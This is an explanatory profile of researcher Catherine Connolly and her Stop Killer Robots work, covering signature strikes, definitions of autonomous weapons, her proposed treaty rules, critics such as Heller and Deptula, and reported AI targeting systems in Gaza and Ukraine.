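# Catherine Connolly on AI targeting, digital dehumanisation and a treaty on autonomous weapons

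## Who Catherine Connolly is and what she worked on

Catherine Connolly is an Irish researcher in international law who managed the research team of Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once a person switches them on, these weapons pick their own targets from sensor data and attack. Connolly argued that states should ban autonomous weapons that target people, keep human control over all others, and make both rules legally binding. Her team also tracked the software that armies use to find and recommend targets. The President of Ireland is a different person with the same name.

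According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page from January 2025, Connolly has a BA in international relations and a PhD in international law and security studies from Dublin City University, and an MA in war studies from King's College London. She lectured and did research in Dublin City University's School of Law and Government and won a postdoctoral fellowship from the Irish Research Council. She joined the campaign in 2021, and the page lists her as manager of Automated Decision Research, its monitoring and research team. The campaign's *Our team* page from August 2026 lists only two other researchers under that team, and its *About Us* page from October 2026 does not list her.

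### Her research on drone strikes

Connolly wrote her doctorate on the American programme of killing suspected militants, mostly by drone. In *Investigating the relationship between targeted killing, American exceptionalism and Kriegsraison* (2019), she argued that the programme had revived Kriegsraison, an old German doctrine under which a state may do whatever it judges necessary for its security, lawful or not. Lawyers generally think the Geneva Conventions of 1949 ended the doctrine. She had already made the case in a journal article, *'Necessity knows no law'* (2017), where she drew parallels between American conduct and Germany's in the First World War.

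Successive American administrations argued that the strikes were self-defence against imminent threats, hit members of armed groups that were fighting the United States, and were necessary and proportionate. Connolly answered that Kriegsraison now survives as a way of arguing, often in legal language. She argued that a government need not reject the law if it can stretch the rules on self-defence far enough. This charge is hard to rebut because any legal justification a government offers can count as more evidence of the doctrine. But Connolly also assessed the strikes under the law of war and human rights law.

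In a part of her thesis that bears directly on her later work, Connolly distinguished "personality strikes" from "signature strikes". In a personality strike, officials put a known person on a list and vet the evidence before an attack. In a signature strike, operators attack unidentified people because their behaviour matches a pattern that the United States associates with militants. The patterns are secret, but press and academic accounts that she cited mention groups of men travelling in convoy or carrying weapons, and people loading a truck with what looks like bomb-making material. She pointed out that carrying a gun is ordinary in Yemen, so such signs are weak evidence there of who is a fighter.

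As an example of how this can go wrong, she cites a CIA drone strike that killed three men near Khost, Afghanistan, in February 2002. The agency apparently took the tallest for Osama bin Laden because the other two seemed to treat him with reverence. According to local reports, all three were civilians collecting scrap metal.

Connolly also set out the case for such strikes. Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, argued that they are normal in conventional war, where soldiers have to judge strangers by what they can see and an organised group of armed men is probably hostile. This defence is strongest where two armies face each other on a battlefield, and much weaker in a district where farmers carry rifles.

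Signature strikes and attacks by autonomous weapons both select targets by matching a pattern rather than by establishing identity. In a signature strike, people do the matching. Connolly stated explicitly in 2019 that the armed drones then in use were not autonomous and that people decided whom, where and when to strike. She also warned against focusing too much on the drone itself, because doing so hides the people who operate it. After 2021 she turned to autonomous weapons, in which the machine does the matching.

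Connolly also published an academic article in 2019 on what she called Israel's "consistent violation of the right to life of Palestinians". She had therefore taken a public position on Israel's conduct well before her team began to record the use of AI in Gaza, which is relevant context for her comments on it.

### Stop Killer Robots and Automated Decision Research

A group of non-governmental organisations formed Stop Killer Robots in October 2012 and launched it publicly in 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. By the end of 2025 it had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. A committee of member groups, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, directs its work. Its main aim is a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

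For years the campaign dealt only with autonomous weapons. In the 2025 report its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, announced that it had widened its work to AI-enabled targeting and software that advises commanders. Connolly's team was already working on these subjects. In June 2024 one of its researchers, Gugu Dube, spoke on a panel about AI and automated warfare in Gaza, and Connolly wrote about target recommendation systems.

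The Stop Killer Robots campaign created Automated Decision Research in 2021 and launched it in 2022. Its three jobs were to track which states support a binding treaty, monitor weapons with autonomous features, and study how societies respond to automated decisions in war and in civilian life. Police forces and border agencies also use software to sort people, and the team studied those uses for lessons about weapons.

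The team's January 2025 staff page lists three people: Connolly in Dublin; Sai Bourothu in New Delhi, who had worked on police and prison accountability; and Dube, who had spent years on arms control at the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation. As well as monitoring state positions and weapons systems, the team produced briefing papers and a weekly news digest.

Much of Connolly's job was talking to people who might influence a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records that, in the year to March 2024, the team presented its work to diplomats in Geneva, addressed the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States, and gave interviews to outlets including the BBC, Wired and Bloomberg. Connolly also wrote a short piece with Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, on how the EU's AI Act and the Council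 of Europe's AI convention treat military and security uses. This matters to the campaign because the AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so governments that want rules for AI in weapons have to find them elsewhere.

The team issued its briefings under its collective name, so a reader can seldom tell which words are Connolly's. The journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, however, published her 2024 article *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* under her name alone, although Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits it to Automated Decision Research. The article sets out her full case for a treaty.

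The team did all of this research for a campaign that had already wanted a treaty for almost a decade when it set up the team. That does not make the findings wrong, but readers have good reason to check them against sources with no stake in the outcome.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

In the 2024 article, Connolly took her definition of an autonomous weapons system from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war. Such a weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates or launches it, the weapon responds to what its sensors detect. The person does not choose or know which target it will hit, or exactly when and where.

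An autonomous weapon uses a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings, such as heat, shape or movement, that it treats as a target. Its software compares data from its sensors with the profile, and the weapon attacks if they match. Connolly quoted the ICRC as saying that it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike". A landmine works on the same principle with a single crude sensor, and its profile is anything heavy enough to press the plate.

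An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide separately whether to strike. It outputs a name, a building or a set of coordinates, and does not fire weapons itself. In a submission to the United Nations, Stop Killer Robots classified the systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza as decision support systems.

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the difference, a pickup truck carrying four people drives along a valley road at night in a war zone.

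Suppose first that an army has a decision support system. The software analyses drone video, phone locations and intercepted calls, and lists a truck as probably carrying fighters. An officer reads the entry and can watch the video, ask what the score is based on, wait for daylight or reject the recommendation. If the officer approves, a crew attacks that particular truck at a particular place and time. The officer may decide badly, and someone with forty entries to clear before morning may barely look at any of them. But the officer could have refused this particular strike and can be questioned about it afterwards.

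Now suppose the officer has a loitering munition instead, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it. An hour earlier, the officer launched it after setting the edges of the valley, a time limit, and a target profile that fits a moving vehicle of a certain size with a hot engine. The truck comes into the camera's view, the readings match the profile, and the munition dives. The officer chose those settings, but which truck was hit depended on who happened to drive past. Nothing in the profile could show whether the four passengers were a family on the way to a hospital.

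Many loitering munitions send video to an operator who has to approve the dive, and a munition used that way is not autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The same drone can be autonomous with different settings, so it is difficult to prove from wreckage or a manufacturer's brochure that an attack was autonomous.

Automated Decision Research's *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) notes that the Kargu-2, a loitering munition from the Turkish company STM, has a system for recognising targets automatically. The paper also cites a UN panel of experts, which reported in 2021 that the version used in Libya could attack without a data link to its operator. This is evidence of what the weapon could do, but it doesn't confirm that a machine chose and attacked a target by itself. Connolly wrote in 2024 that there were no verified reports of weapons that had both chosen a target and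 attacked it without human approval, but that several states were developing and deploying precursors to such weapons.

A profile can describe a person by body heat, gait or weight as easily as it can describe a truck. Stop Killer Robots calls this kind of practice digital dehumanisation, which means reducing people to data that someone or something then acts on in ways that harm them.

### The law of armed conflict and the Geneva talks

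International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, covers both versions of the strike. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so a crowded bus beside the truck may rule out the strike even if the truck carries a commander. Precaution requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to check the target and limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if they learn they were wrong.

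Connolly wrote that before anyone applies these rules, someone must work out whether the law of armed conflict governs the situation and whether the potential target is already wounded, surrendering or captive, since nobody may attack such a person.

The officer using a decision support system can make these judgments about one truck at the moment of the attack, but with the loitering munition has to make them an hour in advance, for every vehicle that might enter the valley. That is far harder if the valley is busy, and harder over a day than over ten minutes. Connolly therefore wanted limits on the area, duration and scale of an autonomous weapon's use. These limits were part of what campaigners call meaningful human control, which means control by a person who understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee and limit its effects.

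States discuss whether to turn such limits into law mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts handles the subject and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In November 2026, Overton wrote in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* that governments had still not agreed on binding rules after 13 years of UN talks.

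## Her argument against machines that target people

Connolly objected mainly to weapons that use sensor data to pick out people. She gave her reasons in *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), a short paper she wrote for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and two years later turned them into proposed treaty rules.

### From data to force

Connolly argues that the weapon's sensors turn a person into measurements, and that a match with the target profile triggers force without anyone first considering that particular person. She wrote that the weapon does not "see" a human being and only senses a collection of data points.

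Connolly placed weapons that target people at the far end of a scale of harms from automated decisions. At the mild end, an algorithm sets students' exam grades, as in Britain in 2020, where the government dropped the system after an outcry. More serious harms occur when software refuses someone a mortgage partly because of where they live, or wrongly flags them for benefit fraud. One of her examples is a Swedish system that stopped welfare payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people. Facial recognition errors that put innocent people in jail come next, followed by weapons that injure and kill. Stop Killer Robots used the term "digital dehumanisation" just as broadly in a video series that included Connolly as a guest and covered topics from facial recognition to privacy at home.

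Connolly conceded that automated decisions based on people's data are "not always problematic", so turning people into data can't by itself be what is wrong with these weapons. Her definition of digital dehumanisation doesn't identify what is wrong either, because it covers any use of data that negatively affects someone. That includes a bank correctly refusing a loan to a person who could not repay it.

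The case for a ban therefore needs further premises, and her 2022 paper gives several. She argues that the harm is death, which no appeal can reverse, that no person judges the individual case, and that a machine cannot doubt itself as a person can. She adds that it is hard to say who is accountable for an unlawful killing. She also asked who builds the target profiles, what data they use, and how a user could know what matches them.

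Her comparison with policing is rather loose. Facial recognition is meant to identify a particular person, and an officer usually makes the arrest. A target profile normally describes only a type, such as a warm upright shape of a certain size, so signature strikes are a closer comparison.

### The rules she proposed

In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Connolly backed a "two-tier" treaty. She wanted it to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and any designed or used to target people. Armies that met legal duties could keep the rest.

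Connolly wanted rules that would make control more than a "box-ticking" exercise. Users would have to know what triggers the weapon, and they would need to understand both the weapon and the place where it is used to predict its effects. A munition that behaves predictably over an empty firing range may not do so over a market town. Limits on time, area and scale help because they reduce how much the surroundings can change after launch.

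The longer a munition is active, the more likely it is to strike a civilian vehicle wrongly. Suppose it wrongly matches two in every hundred civilian vehicles to its profile, and one civilian vehicle passes every ten minutes. Over ten minutes, the chance of a wrongful strike is about 2%. Over six hours, 36 vehicles pass and the chance rises to 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. A larger search area also raises the chance.

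The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is often too optimistic. Software that mistakes one bus for an armoured vehicle may well mistake every bus of that model. A limit on scale, such as on how many munitions an army launches at once, caps the damage from a fault that all the munitions share.

Connolly cited the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for the view that the right mix of controls depends on context, and that where one control is weak, others have to be stronger. This makes the rule workable for very different weapons, but it leaves a lot for negotiators to decide, and she proposed no maximum number of hours or square kilometres.

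### Three weapons under these rules

Many warships carry an automatic gun to shoot down incoming missiles. Deptula (2023), in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, gives the example of the American Phalanx, a radar-guided system that has protected ships for decades. It is autonomous in Connolly's sense because, once the crew switch it on, it picks and fires at targets by itself. But its targets are missiles, its range is short, and the crew can usually see what else is nearby and switch it off. Her rules would allow it but would require the crew to know about any friendly or civilian aircraft that might match its target profile.

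An anti-tank loitering munition is harder to classify. Its target profile describes a vehicle, so the ban on targeting people does not obviously apply, although there are people in the tank. It would be lawful under her rules if its users could predict what it would hit, for example if it flew for twenty minutes over a front line that civilians had left, with a profile narrow enough to exclude tractors and lorries. It would fail the control test if it flew over a busy road for a whole day. Because her second prohibition includes the words "or used", it would arguably also cover a commander who set the profile to pickup trucks in order to kill whoever was riding in them.

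Her rules would ban a sentry gun that fires at human-shaped heat sources, whatever precautions its users took, such as fencing off the area, putting up warning signs, switching the gun on only at night and having a guard watch with a stop button. The ban would apply because the gun would still select people by sensor data and fire without anyone's approval. It would not apply if the guard had to approve every shot.

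### Dignity and judgement

It is not obvious what is still wrong with the gun if the guard understands it and can foresee what it will do. Connolly gave two kinds of answer and did not clearly separate them.

One argument is about judgement. International humanitarian law protects people according to facts that sensors are bad at establishing. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons, explains that an attacker must spare people who are wounded, captured or surrendering, and must also spare civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. A fighter, a medic and a shepherd can all look the same to a heat sensor. A fighter's status can also change within seconds, when he is hit or drops his rifle.

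Connolly also wrote that targeting people by sensor data reduces them to data points and violates their dignity. On this view, such a killing is wrong even if the sensor data match the target profile perfectly and the person killed was an enemy soldier whom a human sniper could lawfully have shot.

Better technology could weaken the judgement argument but not the dignity argument. A camera with good software can already detect far more than a heat sensor. If a weapon recognised white flags and wounds more reliably than a tired soldier does, most of the judgement argument would no longer apply. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, advised campaigners to put dignity first partly for this reason, calling it less susceptible to "technological fixes". They also objected that relying on the distinction between fighters and civilians implies that killing soldiers with such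 weapons is fine as long as civilians are safe.

But dignity does not explain very well why Connolly drew her line between people and objects. A tank crew killed by a loitering munition also die because sensor readings matched a profile, without anyone considering them as individuals. If killing a person on foot this way is an affront to dignity, it is hard to see why killing the crew is acceptable. A defender could reply that soldiers can climb out of a tank but cannot escape their own body heat, which helps a little. The judgement argument explains the line better, because a tank is a military target whoever is inside, while a person may be protected one minute and not the next. The distinction therefore gets most of its support from the judgement argument, which better technology could weaken.

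### The argument that soldiers do worse

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, rejects both arguments. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he objected that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never panics, while real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased. He expects autonomous weapons to eventually follow the law of war better than human soldiers do.

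Heller also rejected the idea, which runs through Connolly's 2022 paper, that machines decide to kill. In his view, the weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so the people who chose the rules made the decision. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Neil Renic, who works on the ethics of war, pointed out in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that Heller himself accepts that nobody can know in advance every target the weapon will attack. They argued that setting up the weapon beforehand is different from deciding in the moment to kill someone. Heller is right that "the machine decides" is loose language, but Connolly's complaint still holds if one says instead that people choose the category and nobody chooses the individual.

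Heller (2025) argued in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the law on surrender relies mostly on visible behaviour. A soldier surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag, and recognising those signs is a matter of recognising objects. This works in clear cases but less well for a man who is unconscious or has broken arms, whom the law also protects. Heller agreed that some situations need human judgement, and gave the example of two boys playing with toy guns. He also thought machines might take decades to match soldiers in close urban combat, and might never do so.

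His test is stricter than his reputation as a defender of these weapons suggests. He would allow an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state that wanted to use it showed that it would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He wrote that he would "happily" join the campaign if the weapons never passed. A gun that fires at any human heat shape would surely fail today. In the near term, he and Connolly disagree less about which weapons are acceptable than about whether to make the ban permanent.

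Heller's hardest question for supporters of a permanent ban is what moral argument could justify it if machines one day killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, since more civilians would then die under the ban. Schwarz and Renic replied that his confidence in the technology is "an article of faith", and that technical performance is the wrong standard for judging killing. Their doubts about the technology are reasonable, but they do not answer his question. Someone who defends the ban on dignity alone has to accept the extra deaths.

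A better reply to Heller starts from the objection he considers most persuasive, that governments will go to war more readily when machines replace soldiers. Connolly's 2024 article makes a version of this argument, that the spread of autonomous weapons would probably lower the threshold for using force. Even if autonomous weapons did less unintended harm than soldiers in each attack, they could still cause more deaths by making wars more frequent.

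### What a comparison would have to show

Heller and Lena Trabucco, a researcher on military technology at Copenhagen, had earlier proposed a way to compare machines with soldiers. *Beyond the Ban* breaks the rule of distinction into separate tasks. In one scenario, an attacker sees women cutting grass with sickles in an area where enemy forces have attacked before. The attacker has to recognise civilian clothing, check for any sign of membership in an armed group, see that the women are cutting grass and not digging in, and tell a sickle from a rifle.

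The scenario happened in Afghanistan, where American soldiers mistook a group of women for armed men, killing one and injuring four. The victims included a six-year-old child. The women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, which made the soldiers think they were men. Trabucco and Heller also cited experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to mistake other people's objects for guns. They noted that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, and cited a 2018 report by Larry Lewis that attributed nearly half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification.

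These figures are good evidence that soldiers make terrible mistakes, but the evidence about machines is much weaker. The article relies partly on a security scanner that reportedly identifies weapons with nearly 95% accuracy. Schwarz and Renic traced a similar figure in Heller's later work to a promotional video for a product meant for shopping malls and hotels.

Even if the 95% figure were true, most of the people flagged in a crowd could be unarmed. Suppose a scanner flags 95% of armed people and wrongly flags 5% of unarmed people. Among 1,000 people of whom 20 are armed, it would flag 19 armed people and 49 unarmed ones. A headline accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of those attacked would be civilians, especially since, as Connolly had noted about Yemen, an armed man may not be a fighter. A soldier with the same error rates would do just as badly, so the example does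 not show that people are better than machines.

Schwarz and Renic listed other technical problems, such as poor training data, bad weather and violent movements that software struggles to recognise. Some of that evidence is from 2020, and AI has improved a great deal since, so a case against these weapons would be fragile if it depended on that evidence. Trabucco and Heller themselves said nobody had done the research needed to settle the comparison.

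They also offered a simple fix for cases where machines cannot tell who is protected, which is to let a weapon attack only categories that are targetable "without question". A tank or an incoming missile comes close to meeting that standard, but a person seldom does, because any soldier may be wounded or surrendering. If applied strictly, their fix would separate objects from people much as Connolly does, though they would move the line if the machines improved.

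### The military case

David Deptula, who commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq in 1998 and 1999, opposes both a ban on autonomous weapons and heavy restrictions on them. Russia and China are developing these weapons, and Deptula argues that a country that gave them up would risk defeat. He also expects them to spare civilians, because machines don't get tired or angry, an uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for a long time before it attacks, and greater accuracy allows smaller warheads. Over Iraq, he ordered strikes with bombs that contained no explosive against air defences that the Iraqi army had placed beside protected sites.

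Most of this does not count against Connolly's proposal. The weapons he lists, such as air-to-air missiles, torpedoes, the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome air defences, attack objects, and she would not ban them for that. The bombs over Iraq show the value of precision, but people chose those targets. He also argued that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate because by definition they select targets. But a landmine also selects its victims, by their weight, and selection protects civilians only if the target profile can tell them apart from fighters.

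His point about rivals is more serious. Even a ban limited to machines that target people would put an army at a disadvantage in ground fighting if its enemy ignored the ban, and Deptula doubts that Russia would obey one. Connolly's arguments about dignity and judgement do not address that problem.

### Whether data makes killing easier

Campaigners often add a psychological claim, that people kill more readily when they see targets as data. Renic and Schwarz (2023) made the fullest case for it in *Crimes of Dispassion*. They drew on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three causes of people taking part in massacres: an authority approves the killing, routine leaves few moments to question it, and the killers stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz argued that autonomous weapons reproduce all three, since users defer to a machine that seems more rational than they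 are, follow a procedure, and treat targets as classified objects. They argued that this process of targeting is what offends dignity, which answers the objection that a bomb does the same thing to a body whoever aims it.

Renic and Schwarz's historical examples include the Vietnam War, where American commanders measured success by body count and soldiers treated anyone in loose black clothing as a possible enemy. Because people did that killing, the example shows the danger of crude categories and quotas, but not that a machine would do worse than a soldier following the same orders. Renic and Schwarz replied that a soldier can at least refuse, which a machine cannot do.

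Surveys offer only indirect evidence. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, noted that nobody had properly tested whether dehumanisation raises public support for such weapons, and described an experiment to do so. The researchers surveyed representative samples of Americans and Israelis, varying how words or pictures presented the targets of a drone strike and whether an operator or a machine had authority to strike. The article gives neither the sample sizes nor the results.

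In two earlier studies by Lushenko and co-authors, support for American drone strikes was highest among people who were told nothing about the target's skin colour, location, sex or gender role. This fits the idea that it is easier to approve of killing someone you know nothing about. But the studies measured civilians' opinions of strikes by human operators, and soldiers with an autonomous weapon may behave differently.

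Trabucco and Heller cite a survey in which more than 60% of people across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If opinion depends on the risk of hitting the wrong person, better technology could change it.

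Connolly's idea of digital dehumanisation also covers more than her proposed bans do. Schwarz and Renic cite a press report that users of Project Maven, an American targeting system, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. People targeted this way are data points in Connolly's sense, and the approval may be little more than a click. But because a person approves the targets, the system is decision support and neither of her bans applies. The bans also would not cover Lavender, the Israeli software that reportedly marked people in Gaza as targets.

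## What she and her team recorded in Gaza, Ukraine and other wars

Connolly's team followed targeting software as well as autonomous weapons, and published most of its findings about particular wars unsigned.

### How the team gathered its evidence

The team worked from public sources. Kayser (2021) used company websites and military news outlets to describe ten systems in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, an early survey for the team and the Dutch peace organisation PAX. In 2023 the team launched an online monitor of weapons systems, which had 25 entries by the end of the year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary* (2023). The team also followed news from several wars and asked readers to send reliable reports of autonomous weapons in use.

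The team's 25 entries include any system with features that pointed towards autonomy, and the team warned that some did not meet its definition of an autonomous weapon. Most of the ten systems in Kayser's survey left the decision to attack with a person, though Kayser thought many "could be configured" to attack without one. One of the ten, Agile Condor, is a computer pod that helps a Reaper drone pick out possible targets, rather than a weapon.

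Sources like these can show that a product exists and what its maker says it can do. Together they can also show trends, such as longer flights and a wider range of targets. They can't show how an army set a weapon on a particular day.

Makers also have reasons to overstate or understate how autonomous their weapons are. Kayser noted that some advertise autonomy as a sign of innovation, while others stress human control because they know the public is uneasy about autonomy. Israel Aerospace Industries did both with the Mini Harpy, a loitering munition that can home in on radar. The company said an operator could stop an attack until the last moment, but it also offered a "fully autonomous" mode. Kayser could only infer that in this mode the munition would attack without anyone's approval.

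The team therefore had good reason to separate reported use from verified use. But the best evidence that a weapon operated autonomously is in military records that outsiders seldom see, so a lack of verified reports is only weak evidence that nobody has used an autonomous weapon.

### The remark about a software change

In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that Israel was using AI to select targets for air strikes and organise the raids. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) describes one system that recommends targets and another, Fire Factory, that calculates munition loads, assigns approved targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. People vet and approve the output of both.

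Connolly said that "just a software change" could turn certain semi-autonomous systems into completely autonomous ones. In DailyAI's *Israel deploys advanced AI onto the battlefield* (2023), her remark follows a passage about Israeli autonomous weaponry and border cameras, but it is unclear exactly which systems she meant.

The remark makes most sense for loitering munitions that wait for an operator's approval, since they already have the camera, the recognition software and the warhead. Kayser made a similar point about the Kargu. Its maker, STM, said that ethically a person should be involved, but that was a policy about how to use the drone, which might still be able to attack without a person.

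Her remark applies less well to targeting software, because someone would also have to connect the software to a weapon. Connolly was describing a possible change and did not claim that Israel had made it. She also asked how anyone could know a system's accuracy unless its makers had already trained and tested it on people.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Press investigations soon revealed more about Israel's targeting software. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) reports that the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helps identify fixed targets such as buildings, while Lavender helps identify people. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, said in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) that the Gospel is the last in a chain of programs, after others that collect and classify intelligence.

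In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an online outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, revealed Lavender through interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. The system reportedly scores people on features such as patterns of communication, social media connections and frequent changes of address. A person with several of these features gets a high score and becomes a potential target. Frequent changes of address are weak evidence in a war that drove most people in Gaza from their homes.

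At the end of 2023, Connolly's team classed the Gospel as a decision support system and found no verified reports that Israel had used autonomous weapons in Gaza. Stop Killer Robots later explained in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon either, because a person separately decides whether to strike and carries out the attack. This classification does not depend on how carefully that person decides.

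The campaign's main objection was the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. According to +972, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or why the software had picked someone. Sylvia, a research analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, notes that media reports describe a perfunctory check lasting under a minute.

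+972 reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. An officer who spent a minute on each person could review the list in about 77 eight-hour shifts. At an hour each, the review would take more than 4,600 shifts. Much of the time such software saves therefore depends on the officer doing little checking.

The campaign also called both systems examples of digital dehumanisation. The term fits Lavender, which ranks people by their data, but fits the Gospel less well. Stop Killer Robots' *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza* warns that such systems could reduce people to traits like ethnicity, gender or gait, but the Gospel reportedly deals with buildings. Its recommendations may not account for the people inside at all, which is arguably worse but is a different objection from reducing them to traits.

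### What a 10% error rate would mean

The campaign's statement on Lavender mentions an error margin of 10%. If one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list was there by mistake, that would be about 3,700 people.

According to +972, the rate came from a check early in the war. Intelligence staff reviewed a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and concluded that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. This was testing on people, much as Connolly's question had implied. The check measured the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so multiplying the rate by the length of the list gives a reasonable estimate of how many people that was. If the sample had 400 people, sampling error would put the true rate at roughly 7% to 13%, or between 2,600 and 4,800 people.

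Other uncertainties matter more. The army was checking its own system, and if staff relied on the same intelligence as the software, they could have missed its mistakes. Lowering the score needed to mark someone would lengthen the list and probably raise the error rate. Affiliation with Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because Hamas ran Gaza's civil administration as well as an armed force.

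However, the 3,700 is a count of people marked, not killed, and the figures do not show how many of them Israel attacked. They also leave out any relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on people Lavender had marked correctly.

The Israeli military disputes this account, saying that such systems help analysts manage intelligence and do not create targets autonomously. In April 2024 it told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

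In both accounts a person makes the final decision, so the main factual dispute is how much checking took place. Outsiders cannot settle it because the military has not given them access to the systems. Sylvia argues that the number of targets struck in the first weeks makes careful control unlikely. The number is some evidence for this, although a large enough staff could examine many targets.

Sylvia does not blame the software alone. The same kind of tool could make attacks more accurate if an army demanded strong evidence before accepting a target, but she thinks Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting instead of refining it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises a related concern about four digital tools used in Gaza, which the organisation had found relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

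### Drones in Ukraine and elsewhere

In Ukraine, the team mostly recorded weapons. At the end of 2023 it noted reports that Ukraine had used the Saker Scout, a small attack drone, in autonomous mode against pre-programmed military targets, but it could not tell how widely this had happened. It also recorded reports that Russia had used two loitering munitions, the KUB (or KUB-BLA) and the Lancet. The team noted that Ukraine had an AI tool that processed data and recommended targets.

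The KUB shows why these entries are hard to interpret. The Russian companies Kalashnikov and ZALA Aero developed it, and it can fly for 30 minutes with a payload of up to 3 kilograms. According to Kayser, an operator can give it a target's coordinates or upload an image of the type of target it should look for. It would be an autonomous weapon only if it searched for a match to an image and attacked without approval, and readers cannot tell whether that happened from a report that Russia fired one.

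It is similarly unclear whether the Lancet chooses its own targets. Novichkov (2025), in *IDEX 2025*, reported that ZALA had shown an updated export version with AI that recognises military and civilian targets. Such software may choose what to attack, or it may only help an operator aim. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, has been less cautious than Connolly's team was and lists both the Lancet and the Saker Scout as autonomous weapons.

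The team covered other wars only briefly, noting reports that Turkey had used Bayraktar TB2 drones in the Kurdistan region of Iraq and that Azerbaijan had used Harop loitering munitions in its September 2023 attack on Nagorno-Karabakh. Crews fly the TB2 remotely, so its inclusion is another sign of how broad the monitoring was.

### The first reported autonomous killings

At the end of 2023 the team wrote that there were no verified reports of these weapons identifying, selecting and attacking targets by themselves. Connolly took the same position in her 2024 article. Two reports from 2026 suggest that armies may now be using them this way.

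In June 2026, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist about a test of fully autonomous drones two years earlier, in which the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), by the German broadcaster ntv, places the test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and attributes the claim that drones attacked soldiers there to a Ukrainian arms maker.

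If the account is true, drones killed people without human approval in about the same year that Connolly's article appeared. She could still have been right that there were no *verified* reports, since the test was not yet public, but her statement would have given readers little idea of what was happening at the front. The New Scientist report does not verify the account, because it relies on an industry insider, and arms makers can benefit from a reputation for being first.

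The reported setting is also worrying because a drone that attacks anything in an area has almost no target profile. The choice of area is then the only real protection. Choosing an empty stretch of front line might spare civilians, but not a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender. Connolly's rules would have banned using such drones against people.

The other report, about a Russian drone, draws on physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small winged drone apparently heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukraine's military and investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).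 *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone carried a small Nvidia computer and that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

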